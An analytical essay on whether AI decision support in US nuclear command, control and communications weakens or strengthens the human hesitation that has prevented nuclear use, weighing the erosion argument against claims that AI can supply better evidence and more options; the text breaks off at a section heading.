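# Does AI Decision Support Weaken the Human Restraint That Has Prevented Nuclear Use?

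## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI can enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, procedures and communication links through which a state learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. People in this system hesitated at a few moments in the Cold War, and some analysts think their hesitation prevented nuclear use. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, a naval officer aboard a Soviet submarine near Cuba, by most accounts withheld his agreement to fire a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet satellite warning centre, reported an apparent American missile launch as a false alarm. Militaries now want AI decision support, in which artificial intelligence helps interpret warnings and draw up responses while a person keeps the formal decision. Whether this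 would weaken human restraint, strengthen it or leave it about the same depends largely on where the hesitation happens between sensor and launch, and on which parts of that chain the software touches.

### The always/never dilemma

A nuclear-armed state needs its weapons to work whenever the legitimate authority orders their use. If an enemy believes a first strike could make them unusable, it has a reason to strike first. The state also needs the weapons never to go off by accident or on anyone else's order. The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the conflict between these needs its usual name, the always/never dilemma. In his 2017 Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, he warned that a measure that helps meet one need can undermine the other, and that no single balance is right for all times. The US military calls the two needs positive control and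 negative control, as Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*. In plainer English, they are assured use and assured restraint.

Permissive action links and the two-person rule both serve restraint. The links are coded locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer without the code can't use it. The two-person rule bars any single person other than the president from access or control. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) dates the locks to 1970 on American bombers, 1977 on silo missiles and 1997 on submarines, which therefore went without them for the entire Cold War.

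To assure use, a president can pre-delegate, authorizing commanders in advance to fire in certain circumstances, so that the country can still launch if the president is killed or the phone lines are cut. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this extensively, according to Blair, and Washington rolled it back at the end of the Cold War. Pre-delegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, including people confused in the middle of a battle. Arceneaux, a political scientist who compares command systems, argues that states endanger stability when they hand the weapons to lower commanders early in a crisis.

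Feaver also told the senators that engineers have for decades been able to build a launch system with no people in it. He said every generation of strategic leaders understood that building one would be foolhardy. People introduce risks but can also reduce them.

### From detection to launch

Suppose satellites report missiles rising from Russia towards the United States. Their infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and ground radars detect the missiles themselves later, once they have climbed into view. A network called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment collates the reports. It uses dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as drawing on two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Sunlight that causes a false alarm in an infrared sensor should not cause one in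 a radar, but waiting for the radar takes time.

Warning crews at air bases in Colorado and Nebraska then make an initial judgment about whether North America is under attack. If they think it may be, an emergency conference connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands US nuclear forces. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the preceding decade, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined, and the president was left alone with the STRATCOM commander.

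The commander briefs the president on the options and their consequences. Most options are plans prepared in advance, and Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, repeats an old nickname for the exercise, the "multiple choice test". Once the president chooses, officers in the Pentagon's war room ask for a code from a card known as the biscuit. If it matches, they send a launch order shorter than a tweet. The order gives the war plan, the start time, an unlock code and a second code that the firing crews compare with one in their safe. Military command centres hold the codes used in the order, and the president's card only confirms the president's identity.

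| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Missile flight from Russian territory | About 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| Missile flight from a submarine near the US coast | About 15 minutes | Blair |
| First assessment by warning crews | Within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports | Blair |
| Briefing of the president | As little as 30 seconds | Blair |
| President's deliberation and decision | 6 minutes or less in some high-threat situations | Blair |
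| Authentication | A few seconds | Blair |
| Formatting and sending the order | A couple of minutes | Blair |
| Launch of up to 400 silo missiles | Under 5 minutes after the president's order, transmission included | Blair |
| Launch from submarines on patrol | About 15 minutes after the order | Blair |

Bombers need about eight hours to get near their targets. For the silo missiles, Blair's figures add up to about fourteen and a half minutes from first sensor report to launch, not counting the time needed to get people on the line. That is half the flight time of a missile from Russia and nearly all the flight time of one from a submarine offshore. Blair was campaigning against this posture when he published the numbers, so they should be treated with some caution. But the Congressional Research Service, which has no such stake, reports that outside analysts similarly estimate the president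 would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

The president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, which means the president needs nobody's agreement and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, the defense secretary or another official generally verifies that the order came from the president, but Blair says the secretary confirms nothing and can only offer advice. Even on the Brookings account, the secretary would only be checking the president's identity and could not veto the order.

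Time matters because of launch under attack, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. Silo missiles, grounded bombers and command links are vulnerable to a first strike, so waiting may mean losing them. Official policy has long been that the country could absorb a first strike. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said the military never accepted this at the operational level and built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first enemy warhead arrived. Blair calls this pressure "jamming" the president.

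Other analysts, whose view the Congressional Research Service also records, see little danger here. They argue that the president can always wait, because submarines would survive and bombers can take off early, and that no president is likely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out Russian attack. The president may launch under attack, but no rule requires it. It is difficult for an outsider to measure how strongly the process encourages that choice.

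Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe the Russian and American systems as vast, decades-old networks that link hundreds of ground, air and space nodes under a single decision-maker. China has a much simpler system and little Cold War hardware to retrofit, so it can adopt new technology faster. Few other details of the Russian and Chinese systems are public. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), took nearly all his examples from the United States, partly because Washington has at least released doctrine, testimony and declassified files. Most writing on AI and nuclear command also relies mainly on American examples.

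### Human friction

Human friction is the doubt, refusal, delay or required consent that people put between a warning and a launch. An AI tool could remove one of these without affecting the others, so it helps to know where each occurs.

Warning crews and the officers just above them do most of the questioning of warning data, and they can stop a signal they judge false. Blair writes that during the Cold War even the really close calls never reached the president. By 2018, presidents had received notice of still-ambiguous threats on multiple occasions. More countries were testing more missiles, their launches were harder to interpret, and STRATCOM had begun to activate the decision process before anyone had confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile had left the ground. Some of the work of questioning the data has therefore moved up to the president, who has the least time and technical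 training for it.

The president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The crews who carry out the order work under the two-person rule and must match codes before they act.

American service members must obey lawful orders but can legally refuse unlawful ones. Brookings notes that obedience does not protect someone who carries out an order that any person of ordinary sense would know to be illegal. In practice, the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Blair had little confidence in refusal as a safeguard. The launch order normally goes from the Pentagon straight to the firing crews, and a message from STRATCOM canceling it would almost certainly arrive too late.

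Delay can also restrain a launch, even when nobody intends it. If a launch order reaches a submarine without any earlier rise in alert, the boat surfaces to confirm it. If the president wants something other than a prepared plan, staff need hours or days to produce a new one. Feaver said at the 2017 hearing that a president ordering a first strike would need many people to cooperate, and that their questions "would slow down that process" (The Washington Times, 2017). He was distinguishing the case where the president wakes the military from the reverse (Duke Today, 2017). When the president wakes the military, there is time for those questions to affect the decision. When a warning wakes the president, most of that delay disappears, and Blair describes officers running through checklists almost by rote.

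This friction can impede good orders as well as bad ones. If a crew wrongly doubts a valid message, or a conference argues until the silos are destroyed, assured use has failed, and an adversary who expects such failures may be readier to attack. Adding friction by decree can also backfire. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates under very tight restrictions invent workarounds to do their jobs, and their superiors may not know about them. The friction in practice can therefore be quite different from what the manual prescribes.

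### Where software enters the chain

"AI" covers at least three technologies here. Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert when a heat signature passes a set threshold. Machine learning finds patterns in large numbers of past examples, and it is least reliable when a new event differs from those examples. Language models, the newest of the three, generate text. They can write a threat assessment or a course of action that reads like a staff officer's, whether or not the facts support it.

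Rule-based automation has long been used to process sensor data. Saltini and colleagues describe American warning systems that classify and escalate signals automatically once they cross preset thresholds, subject to the two-sensor requirement. Machine learning would refine this classification. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile and so reduce false tracks. Similar tools could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or flag a malfunctioning sensor. These tools might give a crew better grounds for doubting a warning, or they might screen out doubtful data before the crew sees it.

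The next step is data fusion, which combines radar, satellite and intelligence reports into one picture. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, September 2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was seeking AI for this work. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), new data must appear on the operator's screen within five seconds and preferably two, each warning must carry a confidence level, and the system must be able to feed automated command systems as well as people. The project is for missile defense, but nuclear warning uses some of the same radars, so the tool could plausibly end up informing nuclear warning too.

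Forecasting an opponent's next move is more contentious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a one-day workshop of some thirty officials and specialists held in February 2025. Participants put predictions of adversary behaviour among the riskier uses, along with planning, targeting and decision support generally. They wanted any planning tool to learn from ground-truth data, but hardly any exists for nuclear war because there are no past nuclear exchanges to train on.

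Command centres already have software that displays response options and their consequences, and the military now wants to generate new options quickly too. In a November 2024 talk quoted in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025), General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said that if a president asked for something particular, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. This capability is arriving fast elsewhere in the military. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on software agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, for generating options quickly. Faster planning gives a president under time pressure more choice, but it also removes the hours that an unplanned option used to take, which were friction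 in the form of simple delay.

Once a human has decided to launch, software already composes the launch message in the proper format. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to choose the fastest and most secure route for the message when an enemy has compromised some of the communications links. This application almost entirely concerns assured use. Maintenance is the least controversial application. In August 2026 the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for the upkeep of its Minuteman III missiles, whose data are spread across some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The workshop participants saw little danger and some safety benefit in such maintenance uses.

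Officials who defend these plans usually say that a human will stay "in the loop". Strictly, this means the system cannot act until a person authorizes it. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop a system that is already acting, and a system with a human "out of the loop" acts with no such check. The difference is easy to blur. Trevithick summarizes a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers as wanting humans in "or at least on" the loop. One of the panelists, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, promised that a human would always be in the loop, referring to the president's decision to use the weapon. A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a US military research centre, treats such arrangements as settings that authority should move between during operations.

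Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition. If software assesses a warning and ranks the options, the president who chooses among them is still in the loop. National pledges of human control mostly concern the final decision, so they do not rule out nearly any of the uses described above. The harder question is how people treat the advice, especially whether they show automation bias, the habit of following a machine when it is wrong.

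### What is publicly known in 2026

According to the Federation of American Scientists' June 2025 summary, the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for instance to combine data for tactical warning. Machine learning is probably being explored, the summary says, but it is unclear whether anyone is considering generative AI, the family that includes language models. Participants also pointed out that much of the existing equipment is too old to run modern AI, and they knew of no agreed US guidance for judging where AI belongs in NC3.

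A month later, Saltini and colleagues went further, calling it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI was already underway. They base this partly on STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress, which for the first time included a section on NC3 and AI. That is decent evidence of intent. They also cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. This seems weaker, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads, and testing a language model there does not put it in a warning centre.

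However, in the most direct recent assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in June that putting AI into nuclear operations "is clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. Some work continues, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and it used AI for intelligence and planning in the recent operations in Iran. In November, Agahi still described American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data.

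AI's secondary role in 2026 may not last. Admiral Richard Correll, the current STRATCOM commander, told a conference in August that the Pentagon is modernizing NC3 and integrating AI at the same time (Salem, *STRATCOM*). The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of sustaining and modernizing NC3 at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, and design choices made in that decade will be expensive to undo.

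All of these assessments come from people relying largely on unclassified information. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer parts of their account because significant portions of the system are secret. Their paper also notes that most American NC3 systems serve conventional forces as well as nuclear ones, so "AI in NC3" may not be a clearly separate category. An AI tool that the Pentagon adopts for ordinary intelligence analysis could therefore shape what a president hears in a nuclear crisis, even if nobody had decided to put AI into nuclear command.

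## The case that AI support weakens restraint

A president could keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still lose the protection that other people's doubts provide. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes an imagined command chain in which software processes the satellite and radar data, nobody checks the results on the way up, and the leader receives a high-confidence recommendation and then decides. This satisfies the rule about a human in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied about the supposed attack.

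The example is extreme. Critics of AI decision support fear that real command systems could approach it gradually, through a series of tools that each look harmless. Their case, the erosion argument, runs as follows:

1. People between a warning and a launch have doubted warnings for reasons of their own, and their doubt has stopped false alarms from going further.
2. AI decision support reduces the amount of that doubt, or makes it depend on the same software that produced the warning.
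3. Nothing else in the system makes up for the loss.
4. Therefore a person can still give the order after the protection that people used to provide has gone.

The critics' argument depends on a premise they rarely state, that nothing makes up for the loss of human doubt. If AI made false alarms rare enough, a state could give up some of that doubt and still be safer.

### Why the doubt has to be independent

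*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) uses the event tree, a tool from nuclear power station regulation that maps how one failure can lead to another. Its example starts with AI software reporting threat data that don't exist. A backup system might correct the error. If it doesn't, operators might catch it by checking the source data. The risk is the probability that every safeguard fails.

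Suppose, with invented numbers, that the backup misses one error in ten and the operators also miss one in ten. If they fail independently, both miss only one error in a hundred. But if the operators stop looking at the source data and instead read a summary that the backup has already approved, they have no grounds for catching what the backup missed, and the combined miss rate rises towards one in ten. With the same number of people, the system then misses almost ten times as many errors.

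To doubt a warning independently, a person has to draw on something outside the warning data. Petrov, for instance, thought five missiles were too few for a real American attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* applies the same reasoning to November 1979, when a training tape ended up in a live American warning computer. It argues that an AI tool combining all the sensor information would "almost certainly" have mistaken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. That seems too strong, since a tool connected directly to the sensors might have shown that they were detecting nothing. But a tool that got its data from the warning computer could not have distinguished the tape from an attack.

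### Influence before the decision

The argument that AI support weakens restraint concerns the minutes, and sometimes months, before a launch order, whereas official promises cover the order itself. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, develops this argument in his book *AI and the Bomb*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, quotes him as saying that delegation to machines is a continuum that includes informing a decision as well as making one. On this view, software that picks which radar track an officer looks at first has already influenced the outcome.

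*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls what could be lost "meaningful human deliberation", which requires enough time, the ability to compare courses of action critically, and an awareness of the AI system's limits. A president could have full legal control without meeting any of these requirements.

Proponents of this argument emphasize different parts of it. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, argues in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018) that a duty officer in Petrov's position today might be considerably less willing to question the machine. Johnson writes mainly about leaders under stress. Rautenbach, in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), worries about unreliable software giving wrong information to people who expect it to be right, and he thinks the danger could grow "subtly and without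 warning". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, stresses how software can distort the information and choices that reach a leader. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, looks beyond nuclear command to the ordinary intelligence software around it.

Rautenbach and Shanahan both see benefits in some military uses of AI. Rautenbach thinks AI could greatly improve nuclear safety, and Shanahan sees clear value in using it for warhead design and weapon security.

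### How the doubt could disappear

An AI tool that analyses sensor data in seconds could put a president under more pressure to act quickly, even though it ought to leave more time to think. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, considers the extra time a real possible benefit. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that AI could at first sight give commanders more time, but expects it to quicken the pace of war as well. Leaders would then use the minutes saved on analysis to respond sooner. Leaders in a hurry consult fewer people, so fewer people get the chance to object. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, points out that military AI can shorten the time needed to detect threats and coordinate a response even where it has no nuclear role, so conventional forces could create the same pressure.

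Time matters partly because first ideas are often bad. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) rejects much of the alarm about AI and nuclear launch but agrees on this point. Many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the frantic early days, and officials later rejected them. A president with six minutes to decide would have no time to reconsider in this way.

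Deference to AI could remove doubt even if the president had an hour to decide. Johnson gives three reasons why people defer to machines: they assume the output rests on hard science, they believe the software works at a speed and complexity beyond them, and they fear that a machine will overrule or outsmart them. Kania adds that people who rely on algorithms all day may carry the habit to work. Better software could make this worse. Calabria (2026) argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that the sophistication that reduces routine errors also makes the remaining ones more convincing. An officer who has seen a system be right thousands of times has good reason to trust it, and so may not question it when it is wrong. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found American military cadets less prone to automation bias than the general public, so deference may be weaker in trained officers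 than critics assume.

An officer who wants to challenge an output also needs a way to check it. Messmer notes that people can replicate the results of rule-based software but struggle to reconstruct how a neural network, a common form of machine learning, reached its result. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes a hypothetical official who learns from such a network that a launch is "94 percent probable". The official can accept or reject the figure but can't find the step where the network might have gone wrong. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also worried more about outputs that nobody can validate and that are meant for rapid decisions than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure.

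Opacity is more dangerous when an event differs from the software's training data. Developers may have to train warning software on simulated launches of newer missiles because there have been few real ones. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (Klare and Liang, 2024) describes how a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might learn to read quirks of the simulations as signs of war, and then treat a conventional strike as the start of a nuclear one. The program's confidence figure could still be high.

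Fewer people may be handling the raw data by then. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, AI tends to reorganize work so that people leave the technical detail to the system and focus on larger choices. That is sensible in most offices, but in a warning centre the technical detail is where a crew might spot that a heat signature looks wrong. Crews that stop examining such details will probably get worse at it, and a commander may eventually cut their posts. Parke (2023) cites the psychologist John Hawley's finding that people are very poor at supervising automated systems and stepping in when needed. Klare and Liang therefore want the modernized American system to keep the several levels of human oversight built into the old one.

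AI can also narrow a decision by supplying the options. Klare (2020), in *'Skynet' Revisited*, expected humans to keep the final authority to launch while machines did most of the work of judging the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the possible responses. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, fears that menus written by algorithms will leave out creative solutions. If a menu lists four strikes but not the option of waiting for radar data, a hurried president may not think to ask about waiting. But human staff already give presidents a short menu of prepared plans, so AI would weaken restraint in this way only if its menus were narrower or more aggressive than theirs.

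This framing can start long before a crisis. Nazir and Imtiaz describe a planning tool that finds a pre-emptive strike to be the best move in six out of ten simulations. Planners remember that figure, and it affects how they judge a real threat months later. The tool can therefore influence a president's decision even if no software is running in the command centre at the time.

By the arithmetic above, errors that reach every level at once are the most serious threat to independence. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a fault in one model could spread through connected systems, and that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are seeing. An adversary could cause such a fault by tampering with the model's training data. If the warning crew, STRATCOM and the president's intelligence briefer all relied on the same flawed assessment,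 their agreement would look like three separate confirmations even though it rested on a single source. Dual phenomenology could be weakened in the same way. Infrared and radar would still be separate sensors, but if one model interpreted both, a single fault could corrupt both readings.

In 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, but he considered its spread into neighbouring systems almost certain. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes STRATCOM's commander telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. That mission is wider than nuclear warning, so the statement fits Shanahan's worry about neighbouring systems better than a fully automated chain of nuclear command.

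### What would prove the argument wrong

All three premises are empirical, but so far their supporters have reached them mostly by reasoning. Johnson says his arguments are "mostly deductive" because there is little evidence on nuclear escalation. The conclusion depends on these premises, and each of them could turn out to be false.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Human doubt stopped false alarms | Records show that other sensors or routine checks would have stopped the same alarms anyway |
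| AI shortens deliberation | In realistic exercises, leaders with AI support consult as many people and take as long to decide as leaders without it |
| People defer to confident outputs | Trained officers reject a wrong but confident output as often as they reject the same error from a human analyst |
| Opacity prevents challenge | Officers catch as many errors in opaque outputs as in outputs they can trace |
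| Fewer people handle raw data | Warning centres adopt AI and keep as many skilled people examining sensor data for themselves |
| AI menus narrow the choice | Leaders with AI-written options wait, or ask for something else, as often as leaders with staff-written options |
| Errors reach every level together | In tests with planted faults, people higher up catch the errors that people lower down missed |
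| Nothing makes up for the loss | False alarms fall by a larger factor than the pass-through rate rises |

The pass-through rate is the share of false alarms that staff accept as real and send up the chain of command. It matters more than any single mechanism, because a tool could make staff more deferential and still lower the rate by giving them better evidence. The rate could vary between states and over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that experience with AI will reduce automation bias, and that states will be less likely to integrate AI dangerously if they are sure their forces would survive a first strike.

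### Two replies

AI Frontiers finds it implausible that a political leader would follow a machine against their own judgment on so grave a decision, noting that leaders rarely lack confidence in themselves. This is a good reply to the worry that a president would obey a computer, but a much weaker one to the erosion argument, because the leader's own judgment depends on warnings, briefings and options that others have prepared. A confident president who has seen only false evidence of an attack may order a launch without deferring to anyone.

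The more damaging reply is that human friction doesn't always lead to better decisions, as one of Kania's own examples illustrates. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending. Kania argues that the crew trusted Aegis too much after it had misidentified the plane, yet more trust in its data might have saved the people aboard. Her other example, the Patriot air defense batteries involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003, fits her argument better.

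People in a nuclear crisis could make the same kind of mistake. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis on leaders who already believe an adversary is hostile and read ambiguous information as proof. Such a leader might dismiss a correct report that no attack was underway. Saltini and Pan also count excessive distrust of AI as a danger, since an operator may hesitate when speed is critical.

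Human doubt protects against nuclear war only if people doubt false warnings more readily than true ones. A crew that questioned every alarm equally would add only delay. Delay can help when a few more minutes would bring in radar data, but software could impose a waiting period just as well as a hesitant officer could. The argument that AI support weakens restraint therefore requires evidence that people have told false alarms from real ones using knowledge the machines lacked, and that they would stop doing so with AI support.

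## The case that AI support improves the decision

A president who receives a warning today has a few minutes to decide, a short menu of prepared plans and sometimes no adviser on the line except the STRATCOM commander. Supporters of AI decision support compare it with that system. Christopher Ford, who carried out the duties of a senior State Department arms control post in 2020, argues for this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026). He concedes that a president with AI might still make a worse decision than one with experienced advisers and days to think. But a president in a warning crisis will probably have neither, so good software could still be an improvement.

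Some of the delay between a warning and a launch comes from people thinking, and some comes from people retyping data or waiting for a colleague to call back. If software did the clerical work, people would have more time to think, and restraint could grow even though the whole process had become faster.

### What STRATCOM says it wants

General Cotton stated the official position in written testimony to the Senate in March 2025, which Shanahan quotes. Cotton wrote that STRATCOM would use AI and machine learning "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". His successor, Admiral Correll, told an intelligence conference in Tampa that the military should shape AI so that it "strengthens deterrence, preserves human judgment and reduces the risks of miscalculation", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom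 Commander*. In the same speech, he said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, from sensing to command and control, would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

Reducing miscalculation is about restraint, while gaining an advantage over a rival is about winning or deterring a war. Both commanders also talk of "decision advantage", which roughly means deciding better and faster than the opponent. A tool could give a commander that advantage without strengthening restraint, so each promised benefit needs checking separately.

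### Earlier notice and a clearer picture

Correll expects AI to detect signs of change long before a human analyst could, which would give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. Such signs might include missile launchers leaving their garrisons or submarines putting to sea in unusual numbers. Earlier warning could matter more than any time saved after a launch, when leaders have only the missile's fixed flight time in which to decide. With a day's notice that an opponent is dispersing its bombers, for example, a president would have time to telephone the opponent.

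Earlier notice also has a drawback. Blair reported that STRATCOM had begun to activate the decision process before some missiles left the ground. If software flags more ambiguous activity sooner, leaders may spend more time on alert when there is no threat, and the other side's software will flag those alerts.

Supporters want AI to combine sensor data faster once missiles are in the air. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who has also worked for the defense technology company Anduril, argued for this in a January 2025 debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported. Every minute that staff spend working out what is happening leaves one less for the decision. Classifying objects and calculating their flight paths faster would "expand the decision space", she said. Cotton applied the same logic to radar at a STRATCOM hearing in March 2025, when he told senators that losing early detection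 "takes away decision space". He was defending the radio frequencies that radars need and did not mention AI.

In written answers published by the Senate in 2025, *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll supported feeding non-traditional sensors into the attack-warning network to make its warnings more accurate. The extra data would help only if someone could interpret it, and crews already face what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* called an "overwhelming flow" of sensor data. Breaking Defense adds that staff in operations centres may still enter information by hand or read it out over secure phones. If AI took over this work, officers would make fewer copying errors and have more attention for judging whether a warning makes sense.

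Paul Scharre, who opposed Mineiro in the debate, replied that AI has no real nuclear war to learn from, so a system that users had come to trust in peacetime might fail in its first real crisis. This is a serious problem for software that has to decide whether an attack has begun, but less serious for most of the jobs on Mineiro's list. Decades of test flights and space launches show how a rocket appears on sensors, and the laws of motion determine where it will land, so software can learn from real examples to identify a missile and predict its path.

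### Software that supplies doubt

AI could indicate to a frightened officer that an attack looks false, just as it could indicate to a hesitant officer that an attack is real, which is the case critics mostly consider. Agahi suggests that AI could improve how warning systems process and verify information. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, written for an arms control organisation, Higgins (2025) thinks better warning tools could reduce close calls like those of the Cold War.

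Suppose a satellite reports five launches at dawn. A checking tool compares the heat signatures with thousands of recorded ones and finds that they resemble sunlight reflecting off cloud. It also finds that the satellite is at an angle to the sun that has caused errors before, and that a second satellite watching the same area has recorded nothing. The crew sees all three findings on screen within seconds. Without the tool, the crew might still have found them, but it would have had to think to look while under stress and with a senior officer waiting for an answer. The findings would also give a junior officer evidence to show a superior, who might otherwise attribute the officer's doubt to nerves.

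Spoofing, in which an opponent feeds false signals to a sensor or network, calls for similar checks. Correll listed jamming and deception against American sensors among the threats he faces. Software can test whether a reported object moves the way a real missile must, whether independent sensors agree, and whether a data stream repeats an old recording. The last test might have caught the 1979 training tape if somebody had kept a copy for comparison.

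Scharre's objection about missing data is also somewhat weaker for a tool that recognises known kinds of false alarm. Warning centres have never recorded a real nuclear attack, but they have seen plenty of harmless events that briefly looked alarming, so such a tool has far better training material than one that recognises attacks. Wrongly doubting an attack is also less dangerous than wrongly believing in one, at least for a country with missiles at sea. If the United States doubts a real attack, it may lose its silo missiles but can still retaliate from submarines, whereas if it believes a false one, it may start a nuclear war. Wrongful doubt is much more dangerous for a state whose whole arsenal is vulnerable.

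Such a tool might not object to a new kind of false alarm, because nothing in the records would match it, and the crew might take the lack of an objection as confirmation. Designers could reduce this danger by making the tool report "no match with any known cause" rather than "no fault found". The checks would also have to use different data and software from the original warning. Otherwise one fault could both cause the false alarm and prevent the tool from questioning it, which is the loss of independence described in the erosion argument. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, and keeping a warning system that still works with the AI switched off.

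Even a correct objection helps only if people listen, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misreported what their own computer was correctly showing them.

### More options and rehearsed escalation

Ford mainly hopes that AI could improve the president's menu of options. If a president wanted to spare some targets and add others, AI might revise the plan and estimate the civilian deaths it would cause, in time for the president to weigh them. Ford thinks this would allow more moral judgment than the present system does. Cotton, speaking about a new cruise missile, told the same 2025 hearing that his job was to give the president a broad range of options.

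Whether more options lead to more restraint depends on what the president would otherwise have done. A president might choose a small strike on a remote base instead of a huge retaliation, but might also choose it instead of waiting, because it looks bearable. To encourage restraint, an AI tool would have to present the case for waiting as fully as it presents the strikes.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, wants AI for forecasting how an opponent would react. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, imagines American planners considering a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. A model of Chinese decision-making, with profiles of individual leaders, might return these chances:

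| Chinese response | Chance in Peters's example |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear destruction of the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

A planner who believed these figures would see a 12 percent chance of nuclear use and might well abandon the plan. Peters would treat the forecast as one input and leave the choice to commanders and elected leaders. If models can predict such reactions better than humans can, he writes, it is "irresponsible not to use them".

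That is a large "if", because China has never used a nuclear weapon and nobody can check whether the true chance is 12 percent, 1 percent or 40 percent. Keay and Peters (2025) acknowledge in *Learning to Love the Bomb?* that a limited nuclear war has never happened, which makes any conclusion about one provisional. Ford favors AI for designing strike options but disagrees with Peters here. He finds it far from obvious that anyone could automate deterrence or the control of escalation at all, because both depend on the fears, values and politics of particular people.

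Using AI for peacetime planning is more modest and avoids much of this difficulty. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which a language model, supplied with doctrine, historical cases and wargame findings, works through imagined conflicts over Taiwan in 2030 and across several theatres in 2035. The researcher runs each exercise hundreds of times under varied conditions and looks for the points at which a crisis settles or escalates. The stated goal is to explore possible outcomes, not to predict them. If planners find in peacetime that a certain strike often leads to escalation, they can ask human specialists why, which is useful even if the model's percentages are wrong. A commander who saw the same output during a war would have little time to ask anyone.

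### Sorting uses by task

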